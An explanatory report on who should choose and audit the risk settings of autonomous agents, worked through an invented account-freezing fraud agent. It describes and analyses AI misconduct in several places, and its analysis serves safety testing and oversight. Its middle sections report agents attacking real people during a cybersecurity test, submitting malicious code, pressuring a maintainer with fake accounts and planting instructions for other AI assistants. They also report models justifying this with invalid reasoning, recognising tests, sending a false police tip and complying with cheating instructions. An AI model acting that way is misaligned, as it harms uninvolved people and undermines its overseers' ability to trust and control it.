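# Who should choose the risk tolerance of autonomous agents that act on other people

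## Risk settings and the people they affect

An autonomous agent is software that acts with little supervision. It might pay a bill, block a card or steer a car, and a person may check the result only afterwards. Many agents have a risk setting that controls how cautiously or aggressively they act. The company or person who runs the agent can often choose this setting, but the agent's mistakes can also harm people who had no say in it. Lawmakers, regulators, company risk committees and auditors therefore have to work out who may choose the setting and how to tell whether the choice was good.

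### Agents, the people who run them and the people they act on

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead lists features that agents have in common. They plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, add that an agent is permitted to act as well as capable of it, which means that someone gave it permission.

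IMDA covers only agents built on generative models, the technology behind chatbots. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from a forum of four UK regulators, includes any system that takes in data, makes decisions and carries out actions. The broader definition suits risk settings better, because a fraud filter that uses ordinary machine learning can lock an honest person out of their money just as a chatbot with bank access can.

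The parties that build and run an agent are its developer, deployer and user. The developer is the company that builds the agent or its underlying model. The deployer puts the agent to work and can choose its settings, and the user is the person whose instructions it acts on. One party can hold several roles. A bank that builds and runs its own agent is both developer and deployer, and someone who sets up a shopping agent for personal errands is both deployer and user. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the EU places separate obligations on the provider of a model, the provider of a high-risk agent built on it and the deployer of that agent, even if one company holds more than one of these roles.

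A third party is anyone the agent affects who did not choose its settings. Customers of the deployer can complain under their contract or leave, but having a contract does not mean they chose the threshold. Counterparties bargain or trade with the agent, as a seller does with somebody's purchasing agent. They know it represents another person's interests, and they can refuse the price. Members of the public have agreed to nothing, and a pedestrian who steps off the kerb in front of a self-driving car cannot ask how the owner has set it.

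### Forms of risk setting

The simplest risk setting is a threshold, the estimated probability above which an agent acts. On the payments company Adyen's help page, *How do I adjust my fraud risk blocking threshold?*, merchants are directed to a slider that sets how suspicious a payment must look before the system blocks it. A spending cap instead limits the size of an action. Visa's *Security and Trust* gives the example "Buy these shoes, but don't spend over 100 USD", and Visa's network checks each purchase by an agent in real time.

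An approval rule sets when an agent must stop and ask. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment tool for agents that requires a security check on every purchase. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. Steele also reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Loosening an approval rule lets the agent take more risk even if its model stays the same.

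Driving style is the most visible case. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the owner's manual, lists five speed profiles for the system. The default, Sloth, keeps the car under the speed limit, while Mad Max drives fastest and changes lanes often. Tesla requires the driver to watch the road throughout, so the system is a borderline case of "little supervision", but the chosen profile still affects other road users. The public has some organised representation on this issue. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, asked the European Commission and EU member states to reject two of the system's speed functions.

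An instruction can also work as a risk setting, even when it never mentions risk. An agent told to "maximise profit" has a reason to count the deployer's gains but not a stranger's losses. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested more explicit instructions in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best policy in such an auction is to bid one's true valuation, whatever one's attitude to risk, so an instruction about risk gives no reason to change the bid. With no special instruction, language models bid on average 2.67 below their valuation. When told to be risk-averse, they bid 4.71 below, and when told to seek risk, Anthropic's Claude bid 8.40 above.

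Finally, a deployer may get a set of ready-made profiles. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* lists three for businesses that take card payments: "Maximize protection", "Balance risk and revenue" and "Maximize revenue". Each profile combines several thresholds and checks, and a business can instead set its own blocking threshold.

These forms differ in how reliably they constrain an agent. A cap that a payment network enforces still applies when the agent misreads its task, but an agent may ignore or lose track of an instruction in a prompt. IMDA therefore advises companies to prefer limits built into the system, such as removing the agent's access to a tool, over prompts asking it not to use the tool. Anyone reviewing a risk setting should find out how it is enforced before judging whether its level is right.

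### Expected value and attitude to risk

Suppose an agent can take a gamble that pays 20 tokens with a probability of 50% and nothing otherwise. The gamble's expected value, the average of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens. If the agent is offered a sure sum instead, a risk-neutral agent takes it when it exceeds 10 tokens, takes the gamble when it is lower, and is indifferent at exactly 10. A risk-averse agent would accept a sure 8, giving up 2 tokens of expected value for certainty, while a risk-seeking agent would turn down a sure 12. These agents differ in their risk attitude, the way they weigh possible losses against possible gains of equal expected value.

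Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, gave language models this gamble and raised the sure sum from 5 to 15 tokens in whole steps to find where each model switched. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, switched at about 7.6 tokens, so it was risk-averse. GPT-5.1 switched at about 9.3, and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, which the researchers count as perfect neutrality. Other recent models also moved toward neutrality, but Claude Opus 5 was more averse and Claude Opus 5.5 more averse still, with very high rates of refusal. A model therefore has a risk attitude before any deployer changes a setting, whether or not its developer meant to choose one.

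People tend to be risk-averse. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which, depending on the condition, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse and at most 29% were risk-neutral. A risk-neutral agent will therefore often take gambles that the people it affects would decline.

A person's attitude to risk is easy to confuse with what they value. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two diners who agree on how much better one restaurant is than another and on the odds of getting a table there. One tries for the better restaurant and the other books the dependable one, because their attitudes to risk differ. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that a person who takes a small sure sum over a chance of a large one may dislike risk, or may have little use for a large sum. Similarly, a company that sets a low threshold for blocking suspicious payments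 may be risk-averse, or it may be risk-neutral and believe that fraud is very expensive. An auditor cannot tell which from the threshold alone and has to ask for the company's reasoning.

An agent's attitude to risk is separate from the amount of risk it takes. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two coin flips. One wins 10 or loses 1; the other wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5, so a risk-neutral agent ranks them equally, although losing the second would ruin most people. A risk-neutral agent may therefore accept very large risks. The danger an agent creates also depends on its job. IMDA treats risk as a function of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, so a cautious agent that controls a hospital's drug orders may be far more dangerous than a reckless one that books lunches. Risk tolerance, the amount of risk of harm that a chooser accepts in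 exchange for a benefit, has to account for both the agent's attitude and the stakes.

An agent's autonomy doesn't determine its risk tolerance either. IMDA separates the range of actions open to an agent from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides for itself how to reach a goal. DRCF sorts systems into five levels of autonomy, from a tool that does only what someone asks in the moment to an actor that manages resources with little human help. A filter that applies one fixed rule and blocks every payment that looks even slightly suspicious has almost no autonomy but is extremely aggressive, while a highly autonomous agent might double-check everything and rarely act. Reducing autonomy can make errors less likely, as IMDA argues, but someone still has to choose how much suspicion justifies an action.

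### The account-freezing agent

A payment company holds money for its customers and runs an agent to watch for fraud. The agent reads the transactions on each account, estimates the probability that someone is using the account for fraud, and freezes the account when the estimate passes a threshold. The holder of a frozen account cannot spend or withdraw the money until an employee reviews the case. The company can change the threshold at any time.

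The company is invented, but its practice is ordinary. DRCF lists fraud detection among the tasks for which financial firms already use such systems. The Stripe and Adyen products are similar, except that they block single payments rather than whole accounts. In the example, the company is the deployer, its fraud team are the users, and the developer may be an outside supplier. The account holders are customers, and a shop waiting for an account holder's payment is a counterparty to that purchase. A person whom a scammer has tricked into sending money to one of the accounts is a member of the public, and may never have heard of the payment company.

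Whether a threshold is cautious depends on whose risk is being considered. If the company lowers it, the agent freezes accounts earlier and on thinner evidence. This is cautious for the company and for scam victims, because fewer fraudsters get away with money that the company may have to repay. It is aggressive toward innocent customers, who can lose access to their rent money because of a suspicion. A higher threshold is more cautious toward those customers but riskier for the company and scam victims.

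Driving is simpler because a driver and a pedestrian would mostly agree that going slower is more cautious, even though they may disagree about how slowly a car should go. With the frozen account, people disagree about which choice is cautious. A rule to "err on the side of caution" therefore gives a company no guidance, and the company will probably interpret it in its own favour.

Vendors of commercial products tend to define risk from the deployer's point of view without saying so. Adyen tells merchants that a higher threshold means "the more risk you're willing to take on", where "you" is the merchant. Stripe's "Maximize protection" refers to protecting the business. When a business changes its profile, Stripe uses the last four months of payments to show it how much fraud the profile would block and how many payments the business would accept. Neither figure counts the honest buyers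 turned away. The merchant loses a sale with each of those buyers, so they are counted indirectly, but only by the sale's value to the merchant and not by the harm to the buyer.

A deployer can exploit this looseness. *agent-risk* (2026), which proposes a method for assessing changes to agents, warns that a deployer could pick a definition of loss, or a safety margin, that favours approval. It recommends that the deployer declare both before seeing any results, and name the affected parties. The payment company would then have to write down whether a wrongly frozen customer counts as a loss before anyone tunes the threshold.

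### Who might choose

Five candidates could choose the threshold. The deployer is the usual one because it knows its business and answers for the agent's actions. IMDA lets the organisation that deploys an agent judge whether the risk remaining after safeguards is tolerable, without requiring the people who bear that risk to agree. The user could also choose. IMDA suggests that users with different appetites for risk might set their own limits within the organisation's, such as a purchase amount above which the agent must ask. That works well when the money at stake is the user's own, but less well on the road. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that nobody would accept a self-driving system that copied a reckless owner.

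Developers also set risk tolerance, sometimes by removing an owner's control over it. Tesla once let owners set a maximum speed for its driving system, but replaced that setting with the profiles in 2025. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026) that Tesla's head of AI has indicated the company has no plan to restore the setting, although owners are still responsible for speeding fines.

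Of the parties who could choose an agent's risk tolerance, the people it affects have the least access to the setting. Stripe, for example, lets an online marketplace decide whether the marketplace, its sellers or both will manage the fraud rules for certain payments, with no option for buyers to manage them. A regulator could choose on behalf of the people affected, either by fixing the setting or by ruling out part of the range and leaving the rest to someone else. The parties can also share the choice, with one setting limits and another choosing within them.

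Whoever decides has to start by testing what the setting does to other people, and then put a price on the harm it causes them. Next, they have to judge whose attitude to risk should count. They then have to identify the floor, which is the minimum caution the law requires of any deployer, and ask what the prospect of paying damages adds to it. Finally, they have to settle the default, which applies unless someone changes it, and the altering rule, which governs who may change it, how and on what conditions.

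## Testing what a setting does to other people

Stripe's forecasts for its risk profiles leave out the honest buyers a profile would block. Someone has to measure such effects before anyone can sensibly decide who should control a setting.

The test works like a controlled trial. A tester writes scenarios in which identifiable people stand to gain or lose, runs the same scenarios at every setting, and records how often harm occurs and how severe it is. The tester repeats the test whenever the model changes, and the deployer keeps recording harms once the agent is in use.

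### Scenarios with people in them

For the account-freezing agent, a scenario is a transaction history plus some facts that the agent cannot see. One history might belong to a nurse who has just received a large transfer from her sister abroad and whose rent is due on Friday. Another might look much the same but belong to a fraudster who is emptying a pensioner's savings. The tester knows these facts, so they can mark each decision right or wrong and trace its effects on the nurse, her landlord or the pensioner. Without details such as the rent and the landlord, the tester could record a wrongful freeze only as a "false positive", and all false positives would look equally bad.

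Agents built on language models need richer scenarios because they can do more than approve or block. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built 100 such scenarios, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Each scenario gives a model a cybersecurity exercise with one permitted target. People who have nothing to do with the exercise, such as the volunteers who maintain a piece of free software, also appear to be within the model's reach. The whole environment is simulated, so no action affects a real person.

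The researchers scored each run by how far it went along five stages, from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code to them. Grading by stages gives a tester more information than a yes or no, because the worst outcome is often rare, while the steps towards it are common enough to compare between settings. For the payment company, the stages might be a flag for human review, a delayed payment, a freeze of a few hours and a freeze that lasts past the day the rent is due.

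### The same scenarios at every setting

Testing each setting on the same scenarios ensures that differences in harm don't come from differences in the cases. The comparison is simple when the setting is a numerical threshold, because lowering it can only add account freezes as long as the agent's estimates stay the same. But a language model told to "be more careful" may spare some accounts it used to freeze and freeze others it used to leave alone, so the tester has to compare the results case by case as well as in total. Language models can also respond differently to the same scenario each time, so each scenario needs several runs.

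The table gives invented results for the payment company, from 1,000 innocent accounts and 200 fraudulent ones.

| Threshold | Innocent accounts frozen | Holders who miss rent or another essential payment | Fraudulent accounts missed | Victims who lose over a month's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 1 | 90 | 22 |
| 80% | 15 | 4 | 50 | 12 |
| 60% | 60 | 17 | 30 | 7 |

Lowering the setting from 95% to 80% freezes 11 more innocent accounts and catches 40 more fraudulent ones. Lowering it further to 60% freezes another 45 innocent accounts and catches only 20 more fraudulent ones. The company needs these counts before it can decide how many innocent people's accounts it is willing to freeze to protect one person from fraud.

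The test also contains far more fraud than real life does. Suppose only one live account in 1,000 is fraudulent and the agent makes errors at the same rates as in the test. Among a million accounts, the 80% threshold would then freeze about 15,000 innocent accounts and 750 fraudulent ones, or 20 innocent accounts for every fraudulent one. At 60%, the ratio would be about 70 to one. If the agent's estimates were accurate for live customers, at least 80% of the accounts it froze at the 80% threshold would be fraudulent, so these ratios would mean the estimates were wrong. The company should therefore check the estimates as well as the threshold, by measuring how many of the accounts that the agent rates at 80% turn out to be fraudulent.

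### How many clean runs are enough

Sometimes a test finds no harm at all. How reassuring that is depends on the number of runs. Suppose that a setting harms a third party in a fraction *p* of its decisions. The probability that *n* independent runs all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest harm rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence, set that probability to 5%:

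(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 0.3%. If the agent then makes a million decisions, the clean test is still compatible with 3,000 harms. A company that wants to rule out more than 10 harms in a million needs 300,000 clean runs. One harm during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

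Testing several settings and picking the cleanest weakens the result, because one of them may look clean by luck. With five settings, a tester who wants 95% confidence in all the bounds at once can allow each a 1% chance of error. Since ln 0.01 is about −4.6, each bound becomes 4.6/*n*, or 0.46% after 1,000 clean runs per setting.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, and they often aren't. A company that runs 100 scenarios ten times each has 1,000 runs, but if the scenario fully determines the outcome, the repeats add no information and the bound is 3/100, or 3%. For cases in between, statisticians divide the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of repeats per scenario and ρ is the correlation between repeats. With ten repeats and a correlation of one third, 1,000 runs count as 250 independent runs, and the bound is 1.2%. An auditor can't estimate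 ρ from a test that produced no harms, so a cautious auditor should count only the scenarios.

A fraud filter can score 300,000 old transaction histories quickly. An agent that spends hours on each task in a custom-built simulation will rarely get that many test runs. For such agents, an enforced cap is more useful than a test that finds no problems, because the cap holds even in cases nobody thought to test.

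### What people do with a dial

A setting affects third parties partly through the person who chooses it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied that person directly in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Each of their 597 participants was given ten die rolls and earned one cent for a reported one, two cents for a two and so on up to six, so they could earn more by lying. One group saw the rolls in private and reported them themselves. The other groups delegated the reporting to a machine and differed only in how they instructed it.

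Of the people who reported for themselves, about 95% were honest. When participants had to write out which number the machine should report for each face of the die, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they chose among three sets of example data to train the machine on, about 50% did. The last group set a dial with five notches between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15% chose honesty. In a second experiment, 801 people could either delegate or report for themselves. About half delegated, and their results were nearly the same as in the first experiment.

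Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that a dial lets people ask for the profit without spelling out the lie. Commercial risk profiles work in much the same way. A fraud analyst might refuse to write the rule "freeze anyone who has just been sent wages from abroad", yet move a slider that has exactly that effect. A good test therefore includes the people who will operate the control. The payment company could give its fraud team the real slider, show half of them the expected number of wrongful freezes at each position, and compare the two groups' choices.

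Lying in the die-roll experiments cost the researchers money, so the results show that a dial weakens restraint but not how people behave when a stranger pays. The same researchers also ran a tax experiment in which 35% of the income that participants declared went to the Red Cross, so under-reporting took money from a charity. Participants in that experiment wrote instructions instead of setting a dial. Those who instructed a machine meant it to declare 82.9% of their income, compared with 85.0% for those who instructed a person. That gap is small, and the experiment doesn't show how a profit dial would affect honesty when a charity stands to lose money.

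The agents themselves differed much more. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and about 95% in the die-roll task. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all long superseded, so these rates don't show how current models behave. The finding about the dial is less dated because it concerns what people ask for.

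Köbis and colleagues also tested three warnings against cheating: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat ban on misreporting. They put each warning either in the system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's request. The ban at the end of the request worked best, although it usually did not eliminate cheating. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, followed the warnings far more readily than the newer ones did. The wording of a limit and its position in the prompt are therefore part of the setting, and a tester should use the exact text that the deployer will use.

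### The caution a model starts with

A model already has a risk attitude before a deployer adjusts its instructions. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) ran five tasks 100 times each on 50 language models. In one task, the model has $10 and may bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times its amount. Each dollar bet gains about 15 cents on average (0.33 × 2.50 − 0.67 × 1.00), so a risk-neutral agent would bet all ten. Some models always did, while others bet nothing or a token sum. Each model was fairly consistent from task to task, but models from the same family could differ sharply.

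The researchers then gave five of the models further training on examples of harmless, helpful and honest behaviour. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%, and the model remained more cautious even when prompted to be more willing to take risks. In a separate exercise, models forecast companies' spending from the companies' calls with investors. Light safety training sometimes improved the forecasts, while heavy training made them too low.

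This resistance matters most to anyone testing a setting, because a slider that works by changing a sentence in the prompt may hardly affect a model whose training pulls the other way. The models were betting notional money of their own and nobody else stood to lose, so their caution shouldn't be treated as protection for third parties. A loss-averse model might well choose a freeze as the safe option, even though it would harm the innocent customer.

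Other evidence suggests that instructions do shift a model's attitude to risk, but not reliably to where the deployer wants it. *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines how far people can manipulate models' risk aversion, including by assigning them roles. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini-2.0-flash-lite matched human behaviour in some respects but differed notably in others. Asking an agent to act like a prudent manager may therefore produce choices that no prudent manager would make. Claude's overbidding in the auction experiments was a similar failure. A deployer can learn how far a particular sentence moves a particular model only by running the actual scenarios.

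### When a stated limit does not hold

The most thorough recent evidence on limits stated in words comes from an accident during a cybersecurity exercise that AISI set several models in July 2026. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched some safety filters off to see what the models were capable of. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the figure for Anthropic's model, Claude Mythos 5, as 9 of 43 runs, or 21% (95% interval roughly 11% to 35%).

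In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model had described the people it was targeting as characters in the exercise, so it might have stopped if it had known they were real.

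Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident in simulation. Agents on long tasks periodically summarize their work so far, because they can hold only a limited amount of text. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, inserted statements that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was live, and let Mythos 5 continue from there. It still attacked in every sample, even with 16 insertions. When the researchers asked it directly, about four insertions were enough for it to answer more than half the time that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person.

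An explicit prohibition worked much better than the facts had. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%). With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. The researchers point out that a deployer would often put such a limit in the system prompt or the user's request instead, and the die-roll experiments suggest that its position matters.

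Six of the seven models in the replay frequently attacked in conditions where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. This gap between answers and conduct was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. Even so, a questionnaire is a poor way to test a risk setting. One of the five tasks that Ouyang and colleagues used asks the model whether it is risk-averse, neutral or risk-loving. An auditor should give little weight to such an answer unless the model's actions agree with it.

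Mythos 5 often reached its conclusion by bad reasoning. For example, it inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers found 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured the view that let the model continue. They suspect that training which rewards finishing the task is responsible, but their evidence is indirect. If they are right, pressure to complete a task can weaken a limit that depends on the agent's own reading of the facts, such as "Freeze only when the evidence is strong". A cap on the number of freezes per hour avoids this problem if the payment system enforces it.

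In the larger test, with its 100 invented scenarios, the rates varied enormously between models.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
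| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. According to its recorded reasoning, GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because the attack looked too difficult, so it might well attack when that is easier. A tester who counts only harms would rate the two models equally safe. It helps to record why each run caused no harm, or to remove the obstacles and run the scenario again. If the 100 scenarios are the independent units, a score of zero is still consistent with a true rate of up to 3%.

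### Testing again after an update

The same figures show why a test result no longer applies once the model changes. The rate rose across three successive OpenAI models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. It fell from 60% to 0.3% between Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. A deployer who changed no settings during any of these updates could still have ended up with an agent that treated outsiders very differently. Ouyang and colleagues warn of the same problem in finance, where an unannounced update by the developer can disrupt a strategy that a firm has tuned to the old model's attitude to risk.

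Deployers therefore need to know when the model under their agent changes. In practice, this requires a contract that obliges the developer to notify them or to keep the old version available. After being notified of a change, the payment company can rerun its stored scenarios at the current threshold and at those just above and below it. If wrongful freezes at 80% have doubled, the company's setting has in effect become more aggressive without anyone choosing it. The company also needs a new test when its customers change, because a fraud model that worked well on salaried account holders may do badly on seasonal workers, whose income arrives in irregular lumps.

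### What a laboratory test leaves open

Some language models can recognize when they are being tested. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that the exercise might be a test of its alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as intended. The later Anthropic models, which behaved far better, mentioned this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests.

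Tests can also overstate the danger. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated. A model may attack more freely when it treats the people affected as simulated, so the 32% figure for GPT-6 Astra may be too high. The researchers still count those attacks as violations because they went beyond what the task allowed, even in a simulation. But neither result can be directly converted into a rate for deployed agents, and the study covers only cybersecurity exercises, which are very different from freezing bank accounts. An ordinary fraud filter is easier to test in this respect because it only scores transactions and doesn't act differently when it is being tested.

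Simulated people also keep behaving as the tester wrote them. Real fraudsters learn roughly where the threshold is and keep their transfers below it, so a setting that caught 75% of fraud in the laboratory may catch much less after six months. Honest customers adapt too, by splitting up large payments or moving their money elsewhere. Köbis and colleagues note that their tasks had no social component, such as the chance to collude. Deployed agents deal with other agents, and competition can push rival deployers towards aggressive settings that none of them tested together.

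The company can test a new threshold on live accounts by recording which ones the agent would have frozen, while the old threshold stays in force. The test covers real cases at realistic rates of fraud, and nobody loses access to money because of it. It cannot show how customers and criminals would respond to the freezes, because the new threshold does not freeze any accounts. To learn that, the company needs a small, reversible release, with staff ready to unfreeze accounts quickly.

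The hardest gap to close in testing is the third party nobody thought to include. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about a killing. Few people writing test scenarios for such an agent would have thought to include a murder victim's family.

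### Monitoring after release

The police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them, on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the model sent it. The site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, so the site's filter contained the mistake long before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That fairly describes the outcome, but for eleven weeks the people at risk had no way of knowing there was anything to check.

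Reviewing logs is the usual remedy, but it can find incidents only in the logs that someone thinks to search. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which a model might have reached the internet during cybersecurity tests. The scan found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. It missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, including one with a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million, about 2%, for a Claude model to review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

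The data a monitor checks matters as much as how many records it covers. Järviniemi and colleagues relay Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions appear justified. AISI, by contrast, discovered its incident when its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems, and it contained the problem within about an hour. A monitor should watch data traffic, payments and freezes directly, because an agent will find such events harder to explain away if the monitor doesn't rely on the agent's own account of what it was doing.

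If monitoring catches only a fraction *d* of harms, then *n* decisions without a detected harm give an upper bound on the harm rate of about 3/(*nd*), not 3/*n*. Suppose the payment company makes 100,000 decisions in a month and hears of no customer who missed rent because of a wrongful freeze. The bound is 3 in 100,000 if every such customer would complain, but 30 in 100,000 if only one in ten would. To estimate *d*, the company can ask the holders of randomly chosen frozen accounts what happened, then compare their answers with the complaints it received.

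The payment company has better records of wrongful freezes than of missed fraud. Each time an employee reviews a freeze and lifts it, the company learns of a probable mistake and how long it lasted. Fraud that the agent misses comes to light only if a victim reports it, perhaps months later and perhaps to a different bank. A dashboard built from the company's own records will therefore understate missed fraud relative to wrongful freezes, and managers who trust it may raise the threshold for freezing accounts too far. Random checks on accounts that the agent left alone would correct some of this. Letting people who aren't customers report harm would also help, because a pensioner who has sent her savings to a fraudster's account probably has no account with the company and couldn't use a complaints form that requires a login.

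## Working out the costs that fall on others

Counts of wrongful freezes and missed frauds cannot determine the threshold until someone decides how bad each mistake is. A short formula then gives the threshold. The result depends heavily on whose losses are included, and a deployer has reason to include only its own.

### The threshold formula

Suppose an account is fraudulent with probability *p*. Freezing a fraudulent account brings a gain of *B*, and freezing an innocent one brings a cost of *C*. Leaving the account alone is the baseline and counts as zero. The expected value of a freeze is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, so freezing is worthwhile when

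*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

If a wrongful freeze does as much harm as a rightful one prevents, the agent should freeze only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrongful freeze does much less harm than that, the agent should act on much weaker evidence. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version of this rule for machine learning and notes that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

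Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient when no further test is available. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic version, developed by Pauker and Kassirer, which is to treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *H* is the net harm of treating someone who is well. Multiplying top and bottom by *H* gives *H*/(*B* + *H*), the formula above. In medicine, though, the patient who may benefit from the treatment is also the one it may harm, whereas when a company freezes an account, the company benefits and the customer bears most of the harm.

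The threshold depends only on the ratio of *C* to *B*, so an auditor can also work backwards from a threshold to that ratio. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, which means he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same arithmetic, a company that freezes accounts at a 5% probability of fraud is treating a missed fraud as 19 times as bad as a wrongful freeze, even if it has never said so.

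The costs can differ from case to case. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. A single threshold for all payments or all accounts is therefore a compromise.

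One common mistake is measuring costs against different baselines. Elkan criticises a well-known set of loan costs for this, because it charges a bank 1 for turning down a good borrower and 0 for turning down a bad one. The two figures should match, since turning someone down leaves the bank in the same position either way. Another common mistake, which Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against, is counting an outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the cost. A fraud team would do this if it multiplied the agent's score by the sum at stake when the score already rose with that sum.

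### The company's threshold and everyone's

Suppose a missed fraud costs $400, and the payment company bears all of it because it repays the victim. Freezing an innocent customer's account costs the company $10 in staff time and the customer $90 in lost hours, missed work and other trouble. If the company counts only its own costs, its threshold is 10/(400 + 10), or about 2.4%. Including the customer's costs raises the threshold to 100/(400 + 100), or 20%.

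The $90 is an externality, a cost of the company's choice that falls on someone else. It matters for every account with a probability of fraud between 2.4% and 20%. If 100 accounts each have a 10% chance of being fraudulent, freezing them all saves about $4,000 on the ten fraudulent ones, but costs the company $900 and the 90 innocent customers $8,100. This leaves the company $3,100 better off, but the company and its customers together $5,000 worse off.

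Both thresholds are far below the 60%, 80% and 95% in the earlier test, because those were thresholds on the agent's own estimates, which were much too high. The formula needs the true probability. Applying the new costs to the test's error rates, for a million accounts of which 1,000 are fraudulent, gives these results compared with freezing nothing:

| Threshold on the agent's estimate | Fraudulent accounts frozen | Innocent accounts frozen | Share of frozen accounts that are fraudulent | Net gain to the company | Net gain to company and customers together |
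|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 550 | 4,000 | 12% | $180,000 | −$180,000 |
| 80% | 750 | 15,000 | 5% | $150,000 | −$1.2 million |
| 60% | 850 | 60,000 | 1.4% | −$260,000 | −$5.7 million |

The company would choose a threshold of 95%, the most cautious of the three toward its customers, and the agent would still do more harm than good. People at the company could reasonably think that threshold strict. To check whether it is, a risk committee should compare the share of frozen accounts that turned out to be fraudulent with the 20% the formula requires.

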